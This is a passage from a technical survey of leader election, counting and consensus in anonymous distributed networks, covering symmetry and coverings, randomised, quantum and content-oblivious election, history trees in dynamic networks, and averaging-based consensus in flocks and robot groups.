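A network without any symmetry cannot always elect a leader, as the Frucht graph shows. This graph has twelve nodes with three links each, and the only way to map it onto itself while preserving the links is to leave every node in place. Someone with a drawing of the graph could therefore identify each node by its position. The graph also contains a closed tour that visits every node once. The links at each node can be numbered 0 for the link forward along the tour, 1 for the link backward and 2 for the remaining link. Every node then has the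 same view: its link 0 is numbered 1 at the other end, its link 1 is numbered 0, and its link 2 is numbered 2. Nodes running in lockstep therefore stay identical forever, so they cannot single out one of themselves as leader.

A map of the graph would not help the nodes elect a leader, because no node could find itself on it. But if one node swaps its port numbers 0 and 1, it becomes the only node whose links all have matching numbers, so it can lead. Boldi and colleagues give another example, a graph in which no leader can be elected even though one node stays in place under every symmetry.

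If all nodes in a network have the same even number of links, the ports can be numbered so that all views are identical. If the number is odd, this is possible only if some of the links divide the nodes into pairs, as the links numbered 2 do here. Casteigts and colleagues show a network with three links per node that has no such pairing and therefore does not cover a one-node network.

Conversely, a network with obvious symmetries can sometimes elect a leader. Suppose two nodes are each linked to the same three others, and there are no other links. Nodes with three links and nodes with two have different views, so the number of nodes sharing a view must divide both 2 and 3. That number is therefore 1, and all five views differ under any port numbering. Boldi and colleagues prove more generally that if every node in a group of size *i* is linked to every node in a group of size *j*, with no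 other links, the network can elect a leader exactly when *i* and *j* have no common divisor above 1.

This result depends on port numbers. If nodes must send the same message over all their links and cannot tell where a message came from, the two nodes on one side stay alike, and so do the three on the other. Boldi and colleagues model this with fibrations, maps that need to match only the incoming links and can therefore give some nodes more copies than others. Nodes running in lockstep can then elect a leader exactly when every such map leaves at least one node without a copy. The path of three still meets this condition because its middle node is unique, although its ends are now indistinguishable.

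On a tree, a network without closed loops, symmetry can leave at most two candidates for leader. Nodes with a single link immediately send a message to their only neighbour. Every other node waits until it has heard from all its neighbours except one, and then sends a message to that one. Casteigts and colleagues note that either one node hears from all its neighbours before sending anything and becomes leader, or two neighbours receive messages from each other and become joint leaders.

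### Between a leader and a common value

Nodes that cannot elect a leader may still be able to form small groups. In *Groupings and Pairings in Anonymous Networks*, Chalopin, Das and Santoro (2006) ask when nodes can divide into groups of *k*, each with its own label (election is the case *k* = 1). If the nodes know the network's size *n*, they can do so exactly when *k* divides *n* and is a multiple of *q*, the number of nodes sharing each view. For example, four nodes in a ring can form two labelled pairs if they have two different views, but only a single group of four if they all share one view.

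Agreement is possible for every value of *q*, even on the Frucht graph, because spreading the largest input does not require the nodes to differ. The nodes can also compute any other function of their inputs that has the same value for any two sets of inputs they cannot tell apart from their views.

### What random numbers add

If every node has its own source of random bits, the nodes can use them as names. After enough bits no two nodes have the same name, so the shape of the network no longer prevents election. What the nodes know about its size still matters. Chalopin and Godard (2026), in *Leveraging Structural Knowledge for Solving Election in Anonymous Networks with Shared Randomness*, determine what is possible for every kind of knowledge about the network. For networks in general, with a separate random source at every node, they find the following:

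| What the nodes know | Las Vegas (never wrong) | Monte Carlo (always stops) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact size, or a full map | Possible | Possible |
| The size to within less than a factor of two | Possible | Possible |
| Only an upper bound on the size | Impossible | Possible |
| Nothing | Impossible | Impossible |

Nodes that know the exact size *n* can collect all the random names and count them. If they find fewer than *n* different names, at least two nodes have drawn the same one, so the nodes draw more bits. An estimate within a factor of two is also enough, as in Itai and Rodeh's work on rings. Suppose the nodes know that *n* is between 6 and 10 and find seven different views, where a view includes the random names. The size must be a multiple of seven, and 14 is too large, so there are exactly seven nodes.

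If the agents know only that the ring has at most 10 members, three different views could come from a ring of three, or from a ring of six or nine on which the random names repeat. A Las Vegas algorithm can never stop, because its answer must be correct and it cannot rule out the larger rings. A Monte Carlo algorithm can draw names long enough to make a repetition unlikely, collect names for ten rounds and elect the agent with the smallest one.

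The impossibility in the last row rests on quasi-coverings, in which only part of a large network looks like copies of a small one. In Angluin's example, the small network is a triangle and the large one is a tree, such as a long path. No tree covers a triangle, but nodes in the middle of a long path have two links each, as nodes in a triangle do, and they need many rounds to find out that the path has ends. A program that can elect a leader on the triangle therefore almost certainly elects several on a long enough path, for the same reason as on a very large ring of unknown size.

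Randomness therefore makes nodes different, but they still can't tell when to stop. Even if a node's name is unique and the smallest it has heard of, there may be a smaller one further away. If the nodes don't have to know when they have finished, they can elect a leader with a Monte Carlo algorithm and no knowledge of the network.

For nodes that have to know when they have finished, Chalopin and Godard use a counter to measure how far agreement extends. A node resets its counter whenever it learns something new, and raises it by one when all its neighbours have the same information and counters at least as high as its own. A counter of 8 shows that all nodes within eight links have held the same information. The node stops once its counter passes a threshold, which it calculates from the network it has reconstructed and what it knows about the actual network's size. A node that knows nothing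 about the size cannot calculate a safe threshold.

If the views already differ, randomness does not make election possible where it was impossible without it. Chalopin and Godard prove that, for any family of networks with no proper coverings, deterministic, Las Vegas and Monte Carlo election are either all possible or all impossible.

### When nodes share their random bits

Random bits alone do not distinguish nodes that receive the same ones. Suppose that four nodes form a ring with all ports in the same direction, and that two random sources serve two nodes each. If opposite nodes share a source, they stay identical whatever bits the sources produce. If neighbouring nodes share a source, one node in each pair has a clockwise neighbour with the same source, and the other has a clockwise neighbour with the other source. The four nodes can then elect a leader. On any network, one node with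 a private source is enough, because every node has the same number of nodes identical to it, and this node has none.

Chalopin and Godard extend the lifting lemma to networks whose nodes may share sources of random bits. If a covering maps nodes to the same image only when they share a source, every run on the smaller network occurs on the larger one with the same probability. Las Vegas election is then impossible, even with a full map that includes the sources. Their theorem on Monte Carlo algorithms omits this condition on sources but appears to need it. If two linked nodes run in lockstep and receive the same coin tosses, they remain identical and have zero probability of electing exactly one leader.

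### Recovering from any starting state

An algorithm is self-stabilising if it reaches a correct result from any starting state, including one with no leaders, several leaders or corrupted memory. *Informative Trains* (Blin, Gay and Ziccardi, 2026) gives a randomised self-stabilising election algorithm for any connected anonymous network of *n* synchronous nodes. Each node needs on the order of log log *n* bits of memory, whereas earlier algorithms for general networks needed on the order of log *n*. The nodes must all know the same number *N*, which must be at least 1 + log₂ *n*, or 11 for a network of 1,000 nodes.

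A leader continually sends out what Blin and colleagues call trains, which are chains of *N* small messages. Each message consists of its position in the chain and one bit, and each node holds only two messages at a time. The bits together form a counter that increases as the train travels. While a leader exists, fresh trains keep the counters low. If there is no leader, old trains circulate until a counter overflows, which makes a node declare itself leader.

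The algorithm removes surplus leaders by having each leader occasionally mark a train at random. A leader that receives a marked train from another leader steps down. Marks are rare enough that eventually one leader sends a marked train while all the others send only unmarked ones for long enough to be eliminated. If *N* is close to log₂ *n*, this happens with high probability within order *n*³ log *n* rounds. The nodes never detect that the election has succeeded, and they keep sending trains. An algorithm that eventually stopped changing its memory would need order log *n* bits per node.

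### Messages without content

Nodes that have names may still be unable to elect a leader if noise can alter every message beyond recognition. In such a network, called content-oblivious, a node learns only that a message, or pulse, has arrived on a particular link. Delays have no known limit, so a node can infer nothing from the absence of a pulse.

Nodes in a ring can still elect a leader under these conditions. Chalopin, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Announcement*, describe an algorithm for named nodes that know an upper bound *U* on the ring's size *n* and agree on which way is clockwise. At each step, a node sends a pulse clockwise and waits for one to arrive. A node with the number *i* has a target of *U* × *i* steps. Because of the waiting, no node can get more than *n* − 1 steps ahead of another. If *U* = 10 and the two smallest numbers are 3 and 4, those nodes have targets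 of 30 and 40 steps, so the node with number 3 must finish first. It then sends pulses in the other direction to announce that it has won. For anonymous nodes, a related algorithm compares random names bit by bit and succeeds with high probability, using order *n* log² *U* pulses.

Two named nodes joined by one link cannot do the same. A node with a single link can only count pulses, so its name and count determine its output. It cannot change that output after terminating, so more pulses make no difference. Each name therefore always leads to the same output, "leader" or "not leader". Among any three names, two must lead to the same output, and a pair of nodes with those two names elects either two leaders or none.

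Chang, Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond 2-Edge-Connectivity*, extend this to every network that is symmetric about an edge, meaning that it consists of two identical halves joined only by a link between corresponding nodes. A path of four nodes is an example. An algorithm for such a network would give one for a single link, because the two linked nodes could each simulate one half. No deterministic terminating algorithm can elect a leader on such a network, even if all nodes have distinct names and know the network's shape. For anonymous nodes with random bits, the probability of success is at most 1/2. On a single link, if *x* and *y* are the highest probabilities with which a node can end up as leader and as non-leader, then *x* + *y* is at most 1, and the chance of one leader and one non-leader is at most 2*xy*, which is at most 1/2.

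On every tree without this symmetry, even anonymous nodes can elect a leader if they know the tree's shape. In a path of five, each end sends two pulses inwards, and its neighbour responds by sending one to the middle. The middle node receives a pulse from each side and becomes leader. A path of three can also elect its middle node. But if nodes know only that their path has either three or five nodes, they cannot elect a leader and terminate, even if they have names. Named nodes can elect a leader on every tree if they don't have to terminate.

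### Quantum processors

Processors that exchange quantum messages can guarantee a correct election by a fixed deadline on a symmetric network, which a classical randomised algorithm cannot do. *Exact Quantum Algorithms for the Leader Election Problem* (Tani, Kobayashi and Matsumoto, 2007) gives two algorithms that always elect exactly one leader on a network of any shape, in a number of rounds polynomial in *n*. The processors need to know *n*.

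The reason is entanglement, which links the results of measurements on separate quantum bits, or qubits. D'Hondt and Panangaden (2004), in *Leader Election and Distributed Consensus with Quantum Resources*, study processors that receive entangled qubits in advance but can exchange only ordinary messages. For three processors, the W state is

(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩)/√3.

Each term lists one possible set of measurement results, and all three are equally likely. Every processor measures its qubit, and the one that gets 1 becomes leader, with no messages needed. Swapping any two qubits leaves the state unchanged, so the processors start out alike, but every possible result makes exactly one of them different. D'Hondt and Panangaden prove that if each processor starts with one qubit, only this state and equivalent ones allow an election that always succeeds. Any other symmetric state can give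 results in which no single processor differs from the rest.

The GHZ state, (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, provides agreement instead, because all processors measure the same random bit. D'Hondt and Panangaden call it the only state that lets processors agree on a random bit, but this holds only if they decide without using messages. If they can send messages, each can toss an ordinary coin and broadcast the result, and all can output 0 if the number of heads is even and 1 if it is odd. Agreement therefore does not need entanglement, unlike exact election on a symmetric network.

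With quantum links, processors can create the entanglement themselves. Suppose two processors each prepare a qubit that is equally likely to give 0 or 1. By exchanging further qubits, they can test whether the two values are equal without learning what they are. If the values differ, the pair is in the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2, and measuring it elects a leader. If they are equal, the pair is in the state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, which would give both processors the same result. In that case, before measuring, each processor applies the same operation to its own qubit, turning |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into *i*(|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, where *i* is the square root of −1. The |00⟩ and |11⟩ terms cancel, leaving (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2. Both processors follow the same program, and the measurement always makes exactly one of them leader.

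## A network whose links keep changing

In a fixed network, a node can gather information about its surroundings over many rounds because its neighbours stay the same. But phones that exchange radio messages while their owners walk around keep losing neighbours and gaining new ones. The usual model of such a system has *n* anonymous agents that act in synchronized rounds. In each round, an imaginary adversary chooses the worst possible links for the agents, provided that the links connect them all. Each agent then sends one message to all its current neighbours, receives theirs and updates its memory. The agents' program is deterministic, and they do not know *n* unless stated otherwise.

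The agents have no port numbers, because link 0 may lead to a different agent in the next round and so can't be used to recognise a neighbour. An agent can count the copies of each message it receives, but it cannot tell who sent them. Di Luna and Viglietta (2022), in *Optimal Computation in Anonymous Dynamic Networks*, also rule out random names, partly because these weaken the privacy that anonymity is often meant to protect. They note that many people saw COVID-19 tracking apps as a privacy threat even though the apps kept changing each user's random identifier.

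The adversary can slow the spread of information but cannot stop it. While some agents lack a piece of information, at least one link in each round connects them to agents that have it, so at least one more agent receives it. The information reaches every agent within *n* − 1 rounds. Agents that know an upper bound on *n* can therefore agree on the largest input by passing on the largest value they have seen for that many rounds.

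If the agents had unique names, they could also count themselves quickly. Di Luna and Viglietta (2026), in *Computation in Anonymous Directed Dynamic Networks*, describe a rule in which each agent collects all the names it hears and stops in the first round *t* in which it knows at most *t* names. After *t* rounds, an agent knows at least *t* + 1 names unless it already knows all *n*, so every agent stops in round *n* with a complete list.

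### Proportions without totals

Suppose the adversary never changes the links. Three agents form a ring with inputs 1, 0, 0, and six others form a ring with inputs 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. In both rings, every agent with input 1 has two neighbours with input 0, and every agent with input 0 has one neighbour with each input. The larger ring is a covering of the smaller one, so agents with the same input stay in the same state whichever ring they are in. No program can therefore correctly output the number of agents in both rings (3 and 6) or the sum of their inputs (1 and 2). The mean input is 1/3 in both.

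Di Luna and Viglietta prove that agents without a leader can compute exactly those functions that depend only on the proportion of agents with each input. These include the mean, the median, the largest input and the most common input, but not the sum or the number of agents, *n*.

The theorem depends on the input frequencies, which are the shares of agents that hold each input. Di Luna and Viglietta call them complete for this class because agents that can find the frequencies can compute every other function in it without extra rounds. For example, an agent that knows that one third of the inputs are 1 and two thirds are 0 can compute the function for the smallest group with those frequencies, which has one agent with 1 and two with 0. The theorem assumes that the adversary may link an agent to itself or join two agents by several parallel links. Without such links, there are small exceptions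 for networks of one or two agents, since an agent that receives no messages, for instance, can conclude that it is alone.

If the agents know nothing that limits the size of the network, they can settle on the right frequencies but can never know that they have, for the same reason as on a ring of unknown size. If they know an upper bound *N* on their number, they can terminate within *n* + *N* − 2 rounds.

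The two rings also show how a leader would help. Suppose the input 1 marks a leader, so that the ring of three has one leader and the ring of six has two. Agents that know there is exactly one leader can rule out the ring of six. Knowing one total, such as the number of leaders, is enough to turn every proportion into a total. Any known number of leaders will do, but leaders don't help if the agents don't know how many there are.

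### History trees

To find the frequencies, agents need to track which of them can be told apart. Di Luna and Viglietta (2022) introduced the history tree for this purpose in *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks Is Linear*. Each level of the tree corresponds to a round, and each node at that level represents a class of agents that have received exactly the same messages so far and therefore must still be in the same state.

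The following example has the same first round as one in Viglietta (2024), *History Trees and Their Applications*. Agents P and Q have input 1, and W, X, Y and Z have input 0. In round 1, W and X are each linked to both P and Q, while Y is linked only to P and Z only to Q. In round 2, the adversary arranges the agents in a chain, P–W–Y–Z–X–Q. The tree grows as follows:

- Level 0, before any messages: there are two classes, {P, Q} and {W, X, Y, Z}, because the agents differ only in their inputs.
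- Level 1, after round 1: P and Q have each received three messages from agents with input 0, so they stay together. W and X have received two messages from agents with input 1, but Y and Z only one. The second class therefore splits into {W, X} and {Y, Z}.
- Level 2, after round 2: P and Q have each received one message from the class {W, X}. W and X have each received one from {P, Q} and one from {Y, Z}. Y and Z have each received one from {W, X} and one from their own class. No class splits.

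The tree has two kinds of edges. One kind joins each class to the class or classes it becomes at the next level. The other records how many messages each receiver got. For example, an edge with the number 3 leads from the class with input 0 at level 0 to {P, Q} at level 1. The letters are only for the reader. The tree does not show how many agents each class contains, so the agents have to work that out.

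In each round, every agent sends its neighbours the part of the tree it has built so far and merges what it receives into that part. Di Luna and Viglietta prove that no other program can give an agent more information, because its part of the tree determines its state under any program.

The sizes of the classes follow from counting links. Take two classes, *A* and *B*, that exchange messages in a round in which neither of them splits. All members of *A* then receive the same number of messages from *B*, say *m*, and all members of *B* receive the same number from *A*, say *k*. Each link between the classes carries one message in each direction. Counted from *A*'s side there are |*A*| × *m* links, and counted from *B*'s side there are |*B*| × *k*, where |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of agents. Therefore

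|*A*| × *m* = |*B*| × *k*.

In round 2 of the example, each agent in {P, Q} receives one message from {W, X} and vice versa, so the two sets are equally large. The same is true of {W, X} and {Y, Z}. One third of the agents therefore have input 1. If the agents also know that exactly two of them have input 1, they can conclude that *n* = 6.

If there are at least two classes at the start, at least one of the first *n* − 1 rounds has no splits. This is because each split adds at least one class and there can never be more than *n* classes, so splits can occur in at most *n* − 2 rounds. The links in a round without splits connect the whole network, so the equations relate the sizes of all the classes and fix every ratio. The necessary parts of the tree reach every agent within another *n* − 1 rounds. All agents have the right frequencies by round 2*n* − 2, even though the links may change completely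 every round.

Until then, an agent can be wrong. After round 2, P has received no message that reveals the class {Y, Z}. In P's part of the tree, the agents with input 0 have not split, and each of them received two messages in round 1 from agents with input 1. P's equation is then 3 × (agents with input 1) = 2 × (agents with input 0), which gives agents with input 1 a share of two fifths instead of one third.

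Viglietta also uses history trees to show that the agents can elect their own leader exactly when some class at some level of the tree contains a single agent. If all inputs are equal, an adversary can prevent this forever by linking every agent to every other. If the adversary separates one agent from the rest by round *t*, and the agents know *n*, they can all identify that agent and terminate by round *t* + 2*n* − 2. The adversary therefore determines whether an election succeeds, whereas the agents can always agree on the mean or the largest input.

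### Counting from a leader

Work on counting in these networks therefore assumes that somebody outside the system has already appointed a leader, such as the base station of a mobile network. The agents cannot count first and elect afterwards, because they need the leader, or some other known total, to count.

Suppose the leader is linked to all the other agents, which have no links to one another, and this star never changes. In every round, the leader receives four identical messages and each of the others receives one from the leader. If *x* is the number of other agents, then 1 × 4 = *x* × 1, so *x* = 4 and *n* = 5. The leader has all the numbers it needs after two rounds, because the others use the second to report what they received in the first.

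It still cannot safely stop. Suppose that there are 95 more agents, and that the adversary hides them behind the leader's four neighbours, A, B, C and D:

1. In round 1, the leader has one link to each of the four, and A is also linked to the hidden agents.
2. In round 2, the leader has two links to B and one each to C and D. B is also linked to A, which keeps the network connected.
3. In round 3, the leader has three links to C and one to D, and C is linked to B.
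4. In round 4, the leader has four links to D, and D is linked to C.

In each round, the leader receives four messages from agents that have so far received only one message per round, always from the leader. It sees the same thing as in the star of five, although the network has 100 agents. Di Luna and Viglietta use a network of this kind to show that agents cannot terminate as soon as the equations give an answer. In a second network, a class from an early round can stay hidden for as long as the adversary chooses after the leader reaches an estimate of 5, so no waiting time calculated from the estimate alone would be long enough.

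Even a leader cannot always give the other agents different names. If every agent is linked to every other in every round, the leader has to send them all the same message, and agents with the same input receive the same messages forever. Di Luna and Viglietta prove that an agent's output can depend only on its own input and on how many agents hold each input. With a leader, the agents can compute every such function.

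### Knowing when the count is right

Before history trees, most counting algorithms had agents repeatedly share out numerical amounts among their neighbours, much as in averaging. Kowalski and Mosteiro had the best bound, slightly above *n*⁴ rounds. Di Luna and Viglietta reduced this to 3*n* − 2 rounds with termination and 2*n* − 2 without. For 100 agents, that is 298 and 198 rounds, whereas *n*⁴ is 100 million.

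In November 2026 they reduced the time for termination to 2*n* − 1 rounds, or 199 for 100 agents, and proved that no algorithm can guarantee less. With one leader, their new algorithm tests each possible size *m* = 1, 2, 3 and so on at round 2*m* − 1. For each test, an agent uses its part of the tree only as far as level *m*:

1. It finds the last of the first *m* rounds in which it sees no class split. If there is none, or if any level shows more than *m* classes, it rejects *m*.
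2. It solves the counting equations for that round, taking the leader's class to have one member. The sizes must be positive whole numbers that add up to *m*.
3. It adds these sizes together to obtain the sizes of earlier classes, and checks the equations for all earlier rounds.
4. It checks that no class later splits into more classes than its calculated size allows.

If *m* passes, the agent outputs *m* and stops. The correct value always passes, because by round 2*n* − 1 every agent has all of the first *n* levels. In the star, the agents stop at round 9. In the network of 100, the hidden agents become known in round 5, and all agents reject *m* = 5 at round 9.

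To prove that no smaller value can pass, Di Luna and Viglietta give every class a credit. If a class has *a* members and the test calculates *b*, its credit is the smaller of *a* − 1 and *b*. Suppose that some *m* below *n* passes, and that the last round without a split is round *h*. The total credit is at most *m* − 1 at the start, since the leader's class has none. The total then falls by at least one in each round up to *h*. If it stayed the same in one of these rounds, the classes whose real size is smallest relative to their calculated size would send messages only among themselves. In a connected network, these classes would have to include everyone, and *m* would equal *n*. After round *h*, the total is therefore at most *m* − 1 − *h*.

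The remaining *m* − *h* rounds each split at least one class. A class that later becomes *q* classes must have at least *q* members, and step 4 ensures that its calculated size is also at least *q*. Its credit is therefore at least *q* − 1, one unit for each additional class. The later splits require at least *m* − *h* units, but at most *m* − *h* − 1 can be left.

The matching lower bound comes from a fixed chain with the leader at one end and an agent with a link to itself at the other. Because of that link, the last agent receives two messages per round, as it would if the chain continued. The leader's influence takes *n* − 1 rounds to reach the last agent. In the next round, the messages that agent receives first differ from those it would receive in a chain of *n* + 1 agents. This difference takes another *n* − 1 rounds to reach the leader, so the leader cannot tell the two chains apart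 until round 2*n* − 1.

Named agents need *n* rounds, and anonymous agents with a leader need at most *n* − 1 more. With two or more leaders, the time is 2*n* − 2 rounds however many there are, provided that the agents know the number of leaders and not every agent is one. The algorithm also works on one-way links if agents learn after sending how many links they sent over. The best earlier bound for terminating on such networks was exponential. Di Luna and Viglietta used the AI model GPT-6 Astra to write computer-checked proofs of all these results.

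On some networks an agent could stop sooner, because its part of the tree already rules out every network size but one. But checking for this is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient way to do it in general. The obstacle is computing time rather than communication, because the agent already has all the information the check uses.

### Sending the tree in pieces

All these algorithms send whole trees, which can take on the order of *n*³ log *n* bits, or millions of bits for 100 agents. In *Efficient Computation in Congested Anonymous Dynamic Networks*, Di Luna and Viglietta (2023) limit each message to the order of log *n* bits, about enough for a few numbers no larger than *n*. Agents cannot simply send a tree in pieces over several rounds. The pieces do not carry a sender's name, and the neighbours change between rounds, so a receiver could combine pieces from different agents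 into a tree that nobody sent.

Instead, the agents give each class a temporary label, shared by all its members. Two labels and a count describe one message edge of the tree. The agents rank these edges and spread them through the network one at a time, so that everyone builds the same tree. They do not know how many rounds each edge needs, so they start with an estimate, and the leader acknowledges what it receives. If an edge fails to reach everyone, at least one agent notices and spreads an error message, and the agents repeat the broadcast with a larger estimate. They need to do this at most order log *n* times. The agents can count, and compute anything else that is possible with a leader, in order *n*³ rounds. The previous algorithm for short messages needed slightly more than order *n*⁵.

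### One bit per round

In July 2026, Blanc, Di Luna and Viglietta reduced each message to a single bit in *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks with One-Bit Communications*. In each round, an agent sends 0 or 1 to all its neighbours and learns only how many of them sent 0 and how many sent 1. A single message cannot hold even a temporary label, so the algorithm does not use history trees.

It also counts links from both sides. The agents start with one class for each input and choose some of the classes. Members of the chosen classes send 1, all others send 0, and each agent counts the neighbours that sent the opposite bit. Both groups must count the same total number of links between them, which gives one equation for the class sizes. Agents in the same class with different counts then move into separate classes. Once there are *k* classes and *k* − 1 independent equations, the agents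 know the proportions of all the classes, and they can calculate the totals because the leader's class has one member. In the star, the leader sends 1 and counts four 0s, while each of the others sends 0 and counts one 1, so again 1 × 4 = *x* × 1.

All agents need to know the counts, which they spread one bit at a time. To agree on whether anyone holds a 1, for *n* − 1 rounds they pass on the largest bit they have seen, just as they would the largest input. They repeat this agreement for each binary digit, starting with the highest, to find the largest count, then the next largest, and so on.

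With one leader and no knowledge of *n*, the agents settle on the right count within order *n*³ log² *n* rounds, close to the *n*³ for longer messages. If they know an upper bound *U* on *n*, they can also terminate, after order *U* more rounds. With such a bound but no leader, they can still find the proportions. The agents must be able to count the 1s they receive. If they could detect only whether any neighbour sent a signal, they could not work out *n* even with a leader, because a leader linked to everyone could not tell four neighbours from five.

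Blanc and colleagues also prove a lower bound for learning which inputs are present when each is one of *N* possible values, with *N* at least 2*n*. Because the program is deterministic, the adversary can work out in advance which bit every agent will send. It arranges the agents in a ring, grouping the senders of 0 together and the senders of 1 together. At most four agents, those at the two boundaries between the groups, have a neighbour that sends a different bit. The others receive two copies of the bit they sent and learn nothing new.

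To identify the set of inputs, an agent needs about *n* log(*N*/*n*) bits of information, and each round at a boundary supplies only order log *n* bits, including the information in its timing. The *n* agents have to share four such places per round, so the total is at least of order

*n*² log(*N*/*n*) / log *n*

rounds. This holds even if there is a leader, all the inputs are different and everyone knows *n*. For inputs up to *n*², the bound is of order *n*² rounds. For inputs about *n* log *n* bits long it is of order *n*³, which the algorithm matches except for a factor of log² *n*. The bound applies to learning the inputs, so it does not exclude a faster way of only counting the agents.

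## Agents that agree by averaging

Engineers who design groups of robots or sensors use "consensus" more loosely than computer scientists do. Each agent holds a number, such as a temperature reading or a heading, and in every round moves it towards its neighbours' numbers. The group reaches consensus if the differences between the numbers shrink towards zero. An agent needs to remember only its current number, whereas to compute an exact average in linear time it must store and send a whole history tree.

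The rule for agent *i* is

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ(*t*),

where the sum covers the agent itself and its neighbours. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ are not negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

Suppose four agents in a ring start with the numbers 12, 0, 0 and 0, whose mean is 3. Each agent gives a weight of 1/3 to its own number and to each neighbour's.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Largest error |
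|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.67 | 3.11 | 0.33 |

The agents don't need names, because a sum does not depend on who sent each number. They don't need a leader either, because they all follow the same rule. Agents 2 and 4 hold equal numbers in every round, so their numbers can't be used to tell them apart.

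### From expert panels to flocks

The statistician Morris DeGroot studied this rule in 1974 as a model of experts who revise their opinions after hearing one another. In his model, the weight *w*ᵢⱼ measures how much expert *i* trusts expert *j*.

In *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles* (1995), Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues used averaging to model how birds, fish or bacteria come to move together. The simulated particles all move at the same speed. In each step, a particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed distance, including itself, and adds a random error. When 300 particles were packed closely and the errors were at most 3° either way, they all ended up moving in nearly the same direction. With the same errors but a twenty-fifth of the density, they formed separate groups with different headings. With errors of up to 57° and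 an intermediate density, they moved mostly at random.

No direction is special at the start, so a flock that settles on one breaks a symmetry between directions, not between agents. The random starting directions and errors determine which way the flock goes. Vicsek and colleagues reported that order grows continuously from zero as the errors get smaller. According to *Transient phases in the Vicsek model of flocking* (2018), later work showed that the transition is first order, meaning that order appears in a sudden jump.

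*Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules* (Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse, 2003) leaves out the random errors and proves that the headings converge. The proof requires that time can be divided into successive intervals, none longer than some fixed limit, so that the links appearing during each interval together connect all the agents. The links do not have to connect all the agents at any one moment.

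The proof assumes that the agents meet this condition, so it does not show that a real flock would stay together. It also averages headings as plain numbers, so headings of 1° and 359° average to 180° even though they are almost the same direction. The simulations by Vicsek and colleagues avoid this by averaging the directions as arrows, which gives 0°.

*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) applies the same mathematics to robots that meet at one point and to vehicles that move in formation. Identical robots can meet by averaging their positions. To move in formation, each vehicle must also know its intended position relative to its neighbours. These relative positions differ from vehicle to vehicle, so somebody has to assign them beforehand.

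### When the numbers converge

On a fixed network, the agents' numbers are guaranteed to converge if every agent gives some weight to its own number and information can travel from every agent to every other. An average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it, so the range of the group's numbers can never grow. After *n* − 1 rounds, every starting number has reached every agent and has a weight of at least some *d* > 0 in that agent's current number. Every agent's number is therefore below the highest starting number by at least *d* times the starting range, and above the lowest by at least as much. The range shrinks to at most 1 − 2*d* times its former size, and the same happens in every further *n* − 1 rounds.

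The agents may never settle if they leave their own numbers out of the average. If the four agents on the ring start with 12, 0, 0, 0 and average only their neighbours' numbers, they move to 0, 6, 0, 6, then to 6, 0, 6, 0, and alternate between these two forever. Olfati-Saber and colleagues note that some researchers have made this mistake.

### When the limit is the mean

The numbers often converge to something other than the mean. Suppose agents A, B and C form a path with B in the middle, and each repeatedly replaces its number with the plain average of its own number and its neighbours'. In each round, B's number has a weight of 1/2 in A's average, 1/3 in B's and 1/2 in C's, a total of 4/3, while A's and C's numbers each have a total weight of 5/6. The numbers converge to a weighted average of the starting numbers, with weights of 2/7 for A, 3/7 for B and 2/7 for C. If B starts at 21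 and the others at 0, they converge to 9, although the mean is 7.

The mean stays constant for all starting numbers only if the weights are balanced, so that the weights all agents give to any one agent's number also add up to 1. *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004), by Olfati-Saber and Murray, identified balance as the key to averaging on networks with one-way links. On two-way links, agents can achieve it with the rule

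*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + ε Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)),

where the sum covers the neighbours and ε is the same for everyone. Whatever one agent gains over a link, the agent at the other end loses. Convergence is certain on a connected network if ε is less than 1 divided by the largest number of links at any agent.

The agents therefore need to know something about the network to choose ε. Jadbabaie and colleagues set it to 1/*g*, where *g* is any number larger than *n*, and point out that the rule is then not fully decentralised, because every agent must know a bound on the size of the group. The Metropolis rule instead gives each link a weight of 1/(1 + *m*), where *m* is the number of links at whichever of its two ends has more. On the path, both links get 1/3, and the numbers 0, 21, 0 happen to become 7, 7, 7 in a single round. But as Di Luna and Viglietta point out, with this rule agents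 must know how many neighbours they have before they send their messages, which is not possible in the pair's model of changing networks.

If the links change and the weights are not balanced, the agents may still agree, but on a value that depends on which links appeared and when.

### How fast the differences shrink

How quickly the agents agree depends on the eigenvalues of the table of weights. An eigenvalue is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of numbers. The pattern in which all numbers are equal has eigenvalue 1, because averaging leaves it unchanged. On a connected network with two-way links and equal weights in both directions, any set of errors is a mixture of the other patterns. The pattern with the table's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value disappears most slowly.

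For the ring of four, the eigenvalues are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3, which is why the largest error went from 9 to 3 to 1. On a ring of 100 with the same weights, the second-largest eigenvalue is about 0.9987, so the slowest-shrinking error pattern takes about 527 rounds to halve. The number of rounds grows roughly with the square of the ring's length.

Negative eigenvalues affect the speed of convergence as much as positive ones. For the rule with ε, Olfati-Saber and colleagues give the speed as 1 − ελ₂, where λ₂, the algebraic connectivity, is a number calculated from the network's links. That expression is the second-largest eigenvalue, but a negative eigenvalue can be larger in absolute value. With ε = 0.45 on the ring of four, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.8. Errors that alternate between plus and minus around the ring therefore shrink by only a fifth per round, whereas the formula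 implies nine tenths.

A few long-distance links help a great deal. Olfati-Saber and colleagues report that, for 1,000 agents with ten links each, λ₂ can be more than 1,500 times as large when links are randomly rewired as when agents are linked only to their nearest neighbours.

### Approaching agreement without reaching it

Averaging agents usually approach a common value without ever reaching it. That value may not be any agent's input, as with the 3 on the ring of four, so the agents satisfy only the weaker form of validity.

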